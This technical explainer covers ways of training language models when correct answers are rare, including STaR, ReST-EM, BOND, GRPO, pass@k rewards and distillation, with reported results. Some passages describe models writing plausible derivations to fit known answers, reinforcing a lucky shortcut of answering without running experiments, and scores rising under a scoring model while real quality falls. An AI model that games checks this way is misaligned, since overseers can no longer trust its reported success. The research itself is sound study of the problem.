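GPT-J began with a success rate below 1% on two-digit addition, and a single round with hints raised it to 32%. After 16 rounds, its accuracy on sums of one to five digits was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums without the intermediate steps. With hints, it improved on several lengths of number at once, whereas without them it generally had to master one length before it made progress on the next.

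The hints helped less on questions in ordinary language, which came from CommonsenseQA (five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

| Accuracy of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Trained to give the answer without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
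| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, the final score nearly matched the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger. On GSM8K, hints added only another 0.5% of the training problems, so they could hardly have made much difference.

A model given the answer as a hint can write a plausible derivation that ends with the right number. Singh and colleagues tried hints in early experiments but stopped using them because they produced many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues had the same trouble when they instead sampled more randomly to get occasional successes. On addition, GPT-J's working gradually became nonsensical and the model stopped improving. Singh and colleagues sampled about as randomly without this problem. Their models were much stronger, so a larger share of the right answers probably came from sound reasoning.

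Researchers still use STaR for comparison. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses it as the main iterative baseline and notes that STaR's gains in accuracy often come with much worse calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

### ReST-EM and the gains per round

Singh and colleagues call their own version ReST-EM. They applied it to Google's PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 training problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. Accuracy on MATH test problems rose by 5.9 percentage points for the smaller PaLM 2-S and 6.3 for the larger PaLM 2-L. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 points for a small model and 6.4 for PaLM 2-L.

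Most of this improvement came from the first round. On MATH, PaLM 2-L reached 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. On APPS, the second round worsened test results, although accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, where the model learns the particular training problems instead of how to program. APPS has only about a third as many problems as MATH.

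Three rounds of training still did slightly better than one large round. When the researchers drew three times as many solutions from the base model and trained on them once, PaLM 2-L scored 40.3%, 1.6 points below the three-round result. That is a small difference for an experiment they lacked the resources to repeat.

A fairer test of self-written data used about 5,000 questions with one solution each. PaLM 2-L learned more from its own solutions than from human-written ones. The researchers attribute this to the model's own solutions being closer to what it would normally write. The distances above are consistent with that explanation. A correct solution of the model's own may need only a few nats of change, while a human solution may use phrasing and shortcuts that the model would almost never produce, and training has to make those more likely too.

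The trained PaLM 2-L was also more likely than the base model to solve a problem at least once in a given number of attempts. This held for every number that Singh and colleagues tested, and the gap was usually widest at a single attempt. Training raised the model's MATH accuracy with majority voting over 64 answers from 44.0% to 48.8%. But Singh and colleagues concede that the method may not make a single attempt as good as the best of many.

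### Learning only from successes, or from failures too

Filtered fine-tuning discards every failed answer, while most reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of failures. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured how much discarding failures affects accuracy. They trained two models on problems from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000, and tuned each method separately. The table gives the average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks. PPO and GRPO are widely used forms of reinforcement learning, and Reinforce is older and simpler.

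| Training method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Plain filtering | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| Filtering with two corrections | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

The corrections matter because the model takes several training steps on each batch of answers, so the later steps use answers that a slightly older version of the model wrote. One correction reweights each token by how much its probability has changed since then. The other limits how much a single batch can change that probability. Reweighting without the limit did worse than plain filtering.

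With both corrections, filtering came within a point of GRPO on both models. It learned faster for roughly the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a loss of randomness. Training only on successes quickly concentrates the model's probability on a few ways of writing a solution, so later samples contain little that is new. When they loosened the limit on how far an update could raise probabilities, the Llama model's outputs stayed more varied and it did better late in training.

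Most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce came from excluding problems on which every sampled answer was wrong. Filtered fine-tuning excludes those problems automatically, which may be why it performs comparably to GRPO.

The Llama column deserves more weight than the Qwen column because Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even with random rewards, so part of its gain here may have little to do with which answers were right. The comparison also provides little evidence about very rare successes, because Xiong and colleagues drew only four answers per problem. At p = 1%, four answers include a success only about 4% of the time.

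### Learning to match best-of-n in one sample

Some tasks have no pass mark. If a scoring model rates summaries on a continuous scale, for example, a developer can train on the winners of best-of-n sampling. The mathematics is as tidy as it is for pass/fail filtering. Give each output a rank u, the share of the original model's outputs that score lower. For one random output, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner of n draws follows the distribution

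$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y|x) = \pi(y|x)\cdot n\,u(y)^{n-1}$$

which raises the probability of the very best outputs by a factor of n and nearly eliminates the worst. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, prove a general version that allows for ties. Without ties, the average of log u over the winners is −1/n, so the distance from the original model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{best}} \,\|\, \pi) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

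The winner beats a single fresh output with probability n/(n+1), which is the average of u over winners. For n = 64, the distance is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.17 nats, and the win rate is 64/65, or 98.5%. The win rate is how often the scoring model gives the winner the higher score, by any margin.

When outputs can tie, the formula gives an upper bound on the distance. With a pass/fail verifier and p = 1%, most outputs tie. Best-of-64 then succeeds 47% of the time and is 1.5 nats from the original model. Full filtering keeps only successes and returns nothing when all 64 attempts fail, so 100% of the outputs it returns are successes, at a distance of 4.6 nats.

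BOND (best-of-n distillation) trains a student model to produce, in one attempt, outputs like the highest-scoring of n, so that it no longer has to draw n outputs for every answer. In one part of the training, the student imitates these winning outputs. This encourages it to cover the full range of winners, but can leave its outputs too spread out. In the other part, the student writes its own output, and training adjusts that output's probability according to log u, where u is the fraction of the original model's outputs that score no higher. BOND estimates u from a sample of the original model's outputs (16 in one experiment). Used alone, this part can make the student's outputs too uniform. On a news summarisation task with n = 8, an equal mixture of the two parts brought the student close to the best-of-8 distribution on every measure of distance used.

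A large n makes this training compute-intensive and magnifies errors in the estimated ranks. Sessa and colleagues therefore train the student to match best-of-2, then repeat the process starting from the resulting model. The best of two outputs that are each the best of two is the best of four, so six perfect rounds would amount to best-of-64. In their summarisation experiment, rewards from the repeated method kept rising after those from single runs with n = 4, 8 and 16 had levelled off.

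Repeated rounds are especially useful for learning from exceptional outputs. Sessa and colleagues note that a reward of log u mainly teaches the model to avoid bad outputs. Moving an output from the 1st percentile to the 10th raises the reward by 2.3, while moving it from the 99th to the 99.9th raises it by only 0.009. But each new round ranks outputs against the improved model, so an output that was once in the top 1% becomes ordinary, and differences among the original model's best outputs affect the reward more.

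The student still learns to produce whatever the scoring model rates highly. Sessa and colleagues warn that if n is too large, the score keeps improving while real quality falls. In their tests on Google's Gemma models, the repeated version scored higher than ordinary reinforcement learning at the same distance from the starting model. That comparison uses the training score, so it cannot show whether the higher scores reflected better answers. Google also used this method to fine-tune Gemma models for release.

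### Where further rounds stop helping

Progress can stop for three reasons. The model may stop solving new training problems, as GPT-J did without hints. It may overfit the problems it has, as PaLM 2 apparently did on APPS. Or its samples may become too similar to teach it anything. Song and colleagues found that when the model also judges its own outputs, the benefit of filtering disappears within two or three rounds.

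In *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 fine-tuned small models by choosing the data, settings and training format, testing each result and planning the next attempt. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it raised Llama 3.2 3B's score from 5.3% to 72.6% in six iterations. Iterations 7 to 11 all scored lower, and the agent discarded them.

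The early gains on ARC-Challenge came largely from learning the answer format. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so a model at 5.3% was mostly failing to give its answer in the expected form. Atreja and colleagues label the rise to 61.3% "format learning". Much of the later training data came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, so the run does not specifically test self-generated data, though it does show that repeated fine-tuning can peak early. Their remedy for any drop is to return to the last good version, because in their experience such cycles stagnate mainly because fixes are added on top of earlier fixes.

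In *Openhagen Worlds*, Lorup (2026) applied expert iteration to tasks with rare successes. The tasks come from a suite of 27 kinds of simulated investigation, such as finding a counterfeit coin or locating a fault in a circuit. An agent chooses experiments within a budget and commits to an answer, which a program checks. Lorup trained a 9-billion-parameter model on its own successful episodes for three rounds, using 12 kinds of task. Four more rounds covered 23 kinds and added a small share of successful episodes from two stronger models.

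| Success rate | Before training | After 3 rounds | After 7 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve trained kinds of task | 9.0% | 10.3% | 14.8% |
| Three held-out kinds | 8.3% | 6.5% | 16.7% |

The first three rounds kept only 48, 47 and 84 successful episodes. Each later round kept between 333 and 475 of the model's own successful episodes, but Lorup also changed the mix of tasks, the sampling and the rules for ending an episode, so the cause of the faster progress is uncertain. The study covers a single training run.

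Part of the improvement was again in format. Before training, the model often failed to state a legal action, which ended the episode. This happened in 59% of its episodes of group testing, where the agent must find a contaminated sample using few pooled tests. Training raised its success rate on that task from 33% to 80%. The average gain on the other eleven kinds of task it was trained on was 3.4 percentage points.

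The held-out result is encouraging, but it covers only three kinds, so the overall gain could be chance. Two of them improved and the third stayed at zero. Each also closely resembled a kind in the training set; the counterfeit coin puzzle, for instance, is similar to group testing. After a 27-billion-parameter model trained for two rounds on its own successes, its success rate on the held-out kinds also rose, from 39% to 51%, again with one of the three unchanged. Its gain on the trained kinds was too small to distinguish from chance.

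Before training, the 9-billion-parameter model failed every test episode in five of the fifteen main kinds of task. After all seven rounds of training, it succeeded in at most one of 72 episodes for each of the five. The tasks were solvable, since a scripted program succeeded in at least 92% of the episodes for each. In one of them, the agent has to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. By the last round, the model solved about three quarters of the easiest training versions of this task, but still none at the harder levels used in the test.

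Filtering also reinforced the shortcut of answering without intervening. Some tasks asked for the joint effect of two causes, which the agent was supposed to measure by intervening. An estimate from passive observation falls within the accepted margin 7–16% of the time. The model's success rate on these tasks was in the same range, so lucky estimates could make up a large part of the successes it trained on. The share of these episodes in which it answered without intervening rose from 5 of 23 to 19 of 24, while overall success hardly changed. Lorup recommends that, where successes are rare, the filter should also require that the agent ran the right experiment.

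Lorup then used reinforcement learning, which also learns from failed attempts, on a different pair of laboratory tasks. After a short warm-up, the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate on new examples of one task rose from 22% to 72% in a single run. The two experiments do not show which method is better, because the tasks differ and successes on the second pair were never very rare. The model made eight attempts at each problem, which at a 22% success rate usually include at least one success.

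## Reinforcement learning when successes are rare

Each round of filtered fine-tuning trains the model only on examples it generated at the start of that round. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes new answers at every training step, and a run can last for hundreds or thousands of steps. RLVR also uses the failures that filtering discards, by making the model less likely to write answers that scored worse than its other attempts at the same problem.

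### How GRPO scores a group of answers

One of the most common RLVR methods is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. For each problem the model writes a group of G answers, and the verifier gives each a reward R, usually 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The advantage of answer i is the distance between its reward and the group's mean, measured in standard deviations:

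$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the mean of the group's G rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in answers with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

If one answer in a group of 16 succeeds, the mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is 0.242. The success has an advantage of 0.9375/0.242 = 3.87, and each failure −0.0625/0.242 = −0.26. If eight of the 16 succeed, each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure −1. Each success therefore gets much more weight in the update when successes are rare.

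This also gives hard problems more influence on training relative to easy ones. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) measures a problem's weight in training by adding up the absolute values of its answers' advantages. By that measure, the group with one success weighs 7.7 and the group with eight weighs 16, a ratio of about one to two. In filtered fine-tuning without a cap, the ratio would be one to eight.

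This large advantage can also reinforce mistakes. Every token in the successful answer gets the same advantage, including any false starts. If the verifier accepts only one of 16 answers and that answer is wrong, it still gets the full advantage of 3.87.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can change the model. Once a token in a successful answer has become 20% more likely than when the model wrote it, further increases don't improve the training objective. This limit most restricts unlikely tokens, because 20% of a small probability is a small increase. A token that starts at 1% needs about 22 batches to reach 50%, even if it rises by the full 20% each time. DAPO, the variant of GRPO on which *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) builds, raises the upper limit to 28%, which reduces the number of batches to about 16.

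### Groups without a signal

If all the answers in a group fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. At p = 1%, this happens to a group of 16 with probability 0.99^16, or 85%. A training step that gives 16 attempts to each of 128 such problems produces 2,048 answers, but only about 19 of the problems contribute anything. (A group in which every answer succeeds is just as useless, so a problem that the model solves 99% of the time also gives no signal in 85% of groups.)

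A developer can make the groups larger:

| Answers per group | Groups with no success, p = 1% | Answers sampled per group with a success, p = 1% | Groups with no success, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 85% | 108 | 98% |
| 64 | 53% | 135 | 94% |
| 256 | 8% | 277 | 77% |
| 1,024 | Under 0.01% | 1,024 | 36% |

Larger groups make it more likely that a particular problem gives a signal at a particular step, but each success still takes 100 attempts on average at p = 1%. A developer with only a few problems needs larger groups, while one with plenty of equally hard problems gets more useful groups by spreading the same number of answers over more problems.

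Experiments show a similar trade-off. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 answers on 7-billion-parameter models. The models learned most per problem with the largest groups, but small groups worked better when computation was scarce. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), increasing the group size from 8 to 64 answers raised the score from 0.17 to 0.65 on one task and from 0.53 to 0.62 on another. Increasing it to 128 lowered the first score to 0.55 and barely changed the second.

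Many developers instead discard the groups without a signal and sample replacements. The developers of *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and web search, did this. If p₀ is the share of groups they discard, they must sample 1/(1 − p₀) times as many answers, a multiplier that *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) uses to measure the waste. When p₀ is 85%, the multiplier is 6.7. In one set of runs in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), DAPO sampled 49,152 answers per step to train on 16,384. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged less than one percentage point higher on seven mathematics benchmarks than the same model trained with plain GRPO on 16,384 unfiltered answers.

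Replacement keeps every step full of useful groups, but it doesn't help with the hardest problems, because the replacements are mostly problems that the model already solves fairly often. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) proposes moving attempts between problems while keeping the total constant, because some problems need many more attempts than others for a first success.

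If the model cannot solve any problem in the training set, the whole run fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The base model could not do the task at all, so every group of attempts consisted of failures, even though there was no bug. The developers switched to an easier task, planned to increase the difficulty gradually, and began checking before each run that some groups contained both successes and failures.

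### Demonstrations and the habits they teach

Reinforcement learning has little to learn from when a model almost never succeeds, which is known as the cold-start problem. A common remedy is to fine-tune the model on demonstrations first, as DeepSeek did with its reasoning model R1. The demonstrations do not have to make the model good at the task, because raising its success rate per attempt from 1% to 10% cuts the share of groups of 16 attempts without a success from 85% to 19%.

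However, models that start with similar success rates can gain different amounts from the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and went through the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, with four attempts per problem. Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

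Gandhi and colleagues looked for the reason in how the models worked. They had GPT-4o-mini count four habits in the models' written reasoning:

- verification, or checking a result against the target
- backtracking, or giving up an approach that is failing
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Before training, Qwen showed all four habits substantially more often than the small Llama, and more often than even Llama-3.1-70B, which has over 20 times as many parameters. The large Llama generally used the habits more than the small one but still seldom backtracked. Qwen's scores rose sharply from around step 30, as its answers grew longer and it began to verify and backtrack more.

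The researchers then taught the small Llama these habits by fine-tuning it on 1,000 Countdown attempts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had instructed to use particular habits. After the same reinforcement learning as before, this Llama matched or exceeded the original Qwen. When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two.

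Llama stayed at about 30–35% when the examples contained no reasoning, or only filler text of the same length, so the benefit probably didn't come from longer answers. It probably didn't come from copied solutions either, because examples that showed the habits but ended in a wrong answer worked as well as correct ones. The model apparently needed to learn how to search for a solution, and reinforcement learning could then reward the searches that succeeded.

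The examples all came from Countdown, so the habits might have been useful only there. The researchers also trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of general mathematical text, selected and rewritten to display the habits. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, this model did about as well as Qwen, while a Llama trained on similar text without the habits improved little. This is good evidence that the habits caused the gain on Countdown. But trial and error suits Countdown unusually well, and Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful habits to differ in programming or creative writing.

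A follow-up, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), suggests that training does not always strengthen the most useful habits. It examined 15,282 samples of reasoning from 15 models on six benchmarks. Reasoning models corrected themselves and tested hypotheses far more than models without reasoning training, and they admitted uncertainty three to seven times as often. But admitting uncertainty had a weak or negative association with right answers. Other habits, such as expressing confidence that fits the evidence, were most closely associated with right answers.

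The newer study's findings are correlations, whereas Gandhi and colleagues changed the habits and observed the effect. A model has more mistakes to correct on problems that are hard for it, so self-correction could raise its chance of success and still be more common in failed answers. The newer study still gives reason to doubt that more visible deliberation always means better reasoning.

### Hints and easier problems

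A developer who already has solutions to the hard problems can include part of each solution in the prompt. Suppose a solution has two halves, and the model gets each half right once in ten attempts. It then solves the whole problem once in 100 attempts. If the prompt supplies the first half, it succeeds once in ten. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove more generally in *QuestA* that a suitable hint reduces the number of samples needed to roughly the square root of the original number.

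They tested the idea on Nemotron-1.5B, a small open reasoning model. They selected the 26,000 hardest of 220,000 mathematics problems and added the first half of a written solution to each prompt as a hint. They kept the problems the model still solved in at most four of eight attempts, and trained the model on them with GRPO in groups of 16. After 100 steps, they shortened the hints to the first quarter of the solution, filtered the problems again and trained for another 1,900 steps.

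The test problems came without hints. The average success rate rose from 61.8% to 72.5% on the 2024 AIME competition and from 49.5% to 62.3% on the 2025 one. The number of problems the model failed on all 32 attempts fell from five to two of the 30 in the 2024 competition, and from six to three in the 2025 one.

Shortening the hints helped. The average score over five benchmarks rose from 53.1% before training to 60.3% after 2,000 steps with half-solutions as hints throughout, and to 63.3% when training switched to quarter-solutions. A final stage without hints brought no further improvement. Some of the overall gain would have come from further reinforcement learning of any kind, but in a separate comparison the model learned from hard problems much more slowly when it had no hints.

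The hints came from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, so this version of the method needs problems that someone has already solved. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) needs only the final answers. It gives the model the right answer, has it write reasoning that leads there, and trains it to reason in a similar way when it cannot see the answer. This reuses the trick from STaR and carries the same risk that the model will write plausible derivations to fit a known result.

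After an hour of training on biology questions, Qwen3-8B still had its starting score of 30.5% with GRPO, but scored 55.1% when training used the answers as hints. After ten hours, it scored 68.1% with GRPO and 69.0% with hints, so in biology the hints mainly saved time. In chemistry a gap remained, with 73.9% for GRPO and 82.9% for the method with hints.

When developers have no solutions or answers to use as hints, they can add easier problems to the training set. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested several more elaborate methods, including rewards for partial progress and for variety, on a graph-search task that their model had never solved. All of these methods failed, but the model eventually learned the task when the training set also contained easier versions of it.

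### Replaying past successes

Ordinary GRPO trains the model on a rare success for one step and then discards it. The next 16 attempts at the same problem may all fail. With replay, the developer stores the success and adds it to later groups, so that new attempts can be compared with it even if they all fail.

*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* argues that stored answers become less suitable as the model changes, because they increasingly differ from anything it would now write. The paper proposes reusing an earlier trained model instead. The researchers first train a model with DAPO, then start again from the same base model and let the earlier model help with one answer in each group of 16. When the new model picks a token to which the earlier model assigns a much lower probability, the earlier model chooses that token instead. The altered answer is used in training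 only if it is correct, and the help ends after 60 steps.

With both Qwen-2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B, this second run improved faster than plain DAPO and reached a higher accuracy on AIME 2024. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage because it leaves out the compute used in the first run. The method makes most sense for a developer who already has a model from an earlier run. That model must also have learned to solve similar problems, so replay of either kind makes better use of rare successes but does not produce the first one.

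### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Ordinary RLVR rewards each answer separately, which amounts to maximising pass@1. Walder and Karkhanis reward sets of k answers instead, and a set counts as a success if at least one answer in it is right. In the version they used for their experiments, a correct answer gets credit for every set in which it is the only success. If c of n answers are correct, the credit for each is

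$$\binom{n-c}{k-1} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For n = 16 and k = 8, a lone success gets 0.5. If eight answers succeed, each gets 0.0006, because almost every set that includes one of them also includes another. Training therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves and gives almost no weight to those it solves half the time.

The table compares this reward with the ordinary one for Google's Gemma 2 9B. ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The experiment used an easy subset of these puzzles.

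| Gemma 2 9B | Ordinary reward | Pass@8 reward |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, training puzzles solved at least once | 12% | 84% |
| ARC-AGI-1, test puzzles, pass@1 | 2.0% | 26.7% |
| MATH, pass@1 | 22.2% | 20.7% |
| MATH, pass@16 | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| HumanEval, pass@1 | 37.7% | 35.8% |
| HumanEval, pass@16 | 61.0% | 71.9% |

On the grid puzzles, ordinary training stalled, while the new reward improved even the single-attempt score. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, scoring 3.3% with ordinary training and 29.7% with the new reward. On the easier tasks, the new reward slightly lowered single-attempt accuracy, which is a drawback for a developer who wants a better default. Walder and Karkhanis avoided this drop by training with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then with k = 1.

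Chen and colleagues used a similar sequence on Enigmata, a set of logic and number puzzles. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 4.7% of them before training, 12.9% after ordinary training, and 30.8% after a pass@k stage followed by an ordinary one. Some of the difference could come from training for an extra stage, although they report that ordinary training stalls in its later steps. The sequence made little difference for the 32-billion-parameter version, which solved 46.8% with it and 45.2% with ordinary training alone.

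Results on the code-breaking puzzles in the set suggest why. The smaller model initially solved 0.1% of them, and ordinary training raised that only to 1.2%, whereas the two-stage training raised it to 96.9%. The larger model started at 1.5%, and ordinary training alone raised that to 95.8%. That starting rate was apparently high enough for the ordinary reward to work.

In November 2025, Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argued that pass@k is useful for diagnosis but should not be the training objective. Differentiating the formula for pass@k gives

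$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

For any one problem, the pass@k reward therefore pushes the model in the same direction as the ordinary reward, but with a different strength. With k = 8, the multiplier is 7.5 when the model's success rate p is 1% and 0.06 when p is 50%. If every sampled answer fails, the estimated push is zero whatever the multiplier. As p approaches 1, the multiplier approaches zero, so training does little to make the model more dependable. Yu recommends comparing pass@k with pass@1 to see whether a model has solutions it rarely produces, and using other methods to make it explore.

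Yu's algebra is right, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Training sums the gradients from many problems, so changing their relative weights changes the direction of the update. If a rare success on one puzzle teaches the model something that helps with others, more groups will contain a success at the next step. That would explain how the share of grid puzzles that Gemma solved at least once rose from 12% to 84%. Yu's paper is purely theoretical and has no experimental results to compare with this one. Lowering k late in training addresses the vanishing multiplier near p = 1. Yu is still right about failed groups, because no weighting of rewards can extract a signal from a group of 16 failures.

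## Training a model to do without a prompt, a hint or extra computation

A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still solve it regularly when given a better prompt, a worked example, an error message or more time to think. A developer can use the model with this help as the teacher and train the same model, without the help, as the student, so that users get the better behaviour without supplying the help themselves.

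### Absorbing a prompt

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced context distillation. The models had no training as assistants, so the researchers put 14 sample conversations, in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate, before every user's question. This prompt worked, but its 4,600 words took up more than half of the text the models could process at once and required extra computation.

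Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would have had a different effect. A model whose prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63 will predict 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list learns that such lists are common, but it has no reason to begin a new text with 64. Askell and colleagues therefore trained the model to make the same predictions without the prompt as it had made with it:

$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(X|C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

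Here C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. The procedure had three steps:

1. Put the prompt in front of a passage of text. Half the passages came from general training data, and half were questions and answers from the Stack Exchange websites, laid out as conversations with an assistant.
2. Run the original model over the passage and store its 50 most likely next tokens at each position, with their probabilities.
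3. Remove the prompt and fine-tune the model to predict those probabilities, treating all other tokens as a 51st option.

Contractors preferred the distilled model to the one that still had the prompt in 46% of comparisons, at both 52 billion and 13 billion parameters. An even split would be 50%, so the loss was small. However, models with only one sample conversation in the prompt won 47% and 44% of their comparisons with the fully prompted models. The contractors could barely tell the full prompt from the short one, so they might also have missed details that distillation lost.

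### Turning a slow procedure into a direct answer

A teacher's advantage can also come from extra steps, such as rephrasing a question before answering it. *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024) takes its title from psychologists' terms for slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) and fast, automatic thinking (System 1). To choose training answers without an answer key, the researchers ran Llama 2 70B Chat through a slow procedure on each question, usually several times, and kept the most common answer. For a task comparing two texts, they swapped the order of the texts and kept only verdicts that stayed the same. They then discarded the intermediate text and trained the model to give the answer alone.

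| Task | Slow procedure | Direct answer before training | With the slow procedure | Direct answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | Rephrase the question first | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | Rephrase the question first | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia with a misleading opinion in the question | Remove the opinion first | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
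| Judging which of two replies people prefer | Score several criteria separately | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Write out the working | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The student scored higher than its teacher on three of the five tasks, partly because of the majority vote. Without the vote, the score on the last-letter task was 87.5% instead of 98.0%. Much of the gain on that task did not depend on the slow procedure, because training the model on its own most common direct answers raised its score from 30.0% to 69.5%. The same control did not help on coin flips.

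The slow judging procedure wrote about 2,100 tokens per comparison, while the trained judge wrote four. The trained judge's verdict also changed less often with the order of the replies, 12% of the time compared with 30% for the slow procedure.

On GSM8K, the method failed, scoring 7%. About 57% of the training answers were right, so wrong answers alone can hardly explain the low score. A more likely cause is that a model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and these problems need several calculations in a row, each using the result of the one before. Unless the model writes out its working, so that it can read its earlier results, it must finish every calculation before it writes the first digit of the answer. In the STaR experiments, GPT-J also scored low on GSM8K after training without reasoning, which is consistent with this explanation.

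Shortening a model's reasoning is less ambitious than removing it. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops open-source software for language models, trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to reason as briefly as a teacher did. The training did not reward right answers, and the model maintained its performance.

### Letting the teacher score the student's text

In both methods so far, the student learns from text that it did not write under its ordinary conditions. If it makes an early mistake that never occurs in the training text, it has had no practice in continuing from there, and its errors can multiply. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the text and the teacher score it. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 report from the American AI company Thinking Machines, compares ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play chess, and the on-policy version to having a coach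 grade every move of one's own games.

The steps are:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads it in a single pass, which gives the probability that the teacher would have assigned to each token.
3. The score of a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

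If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is log(0.05/0.5), or −2.3. If the teacher gives it 90%, the score is +0.59. Averaged over the student's own text, the scores are the negative of the reverse KL divergence, which is the loss that training minimises:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1}|x_{1..t}) - \log \pi_T(x_{t+1}|x_{1..t})\big]$$

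Here π_θ is the student and π_T the teacher. This reverse loss penalises the student for writing things that the teacher would not. It cannot teach the student a token that the student never writes, so Thinking Machines generally fine-tuned the student on relevant material first. The loss in context distillation swaps the two models, so it penalises the student for giving too little probability to anything the teacher might write.

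In one of the company's examples, the student had to work out how many whole ice cubes were left in a frying pan. It treated this as an arithmetic problem and did not account for the ice melting. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty, because it followed predictably from the text before it.

Scores for each token give the student far more information than one verdict at the end. A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit, and only 0.08 bits on average if the success rate is 1%. If a solution requires ten right choices and the student makes each with a probability of 63%, it solves the problem about once in 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning depends on that one success, while a good teacher can score the choices even in failed attempts. Thinking Machines trained a student on 5,120 answers to a single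 mathematics problem, and the student came close to its teacher's score on the AIME 2024 competition.

Thinking Machines cites figures from Qwen3's developers on how much computation on-policy distillation saves. After fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs, their model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. From that starting point, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip), while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In its own replication, Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to raise Qwen3-8B-Base from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. It estimates that reaching 70% by more fine-tuning on teacher outputs would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether one counts the computation used to produce those outputs.

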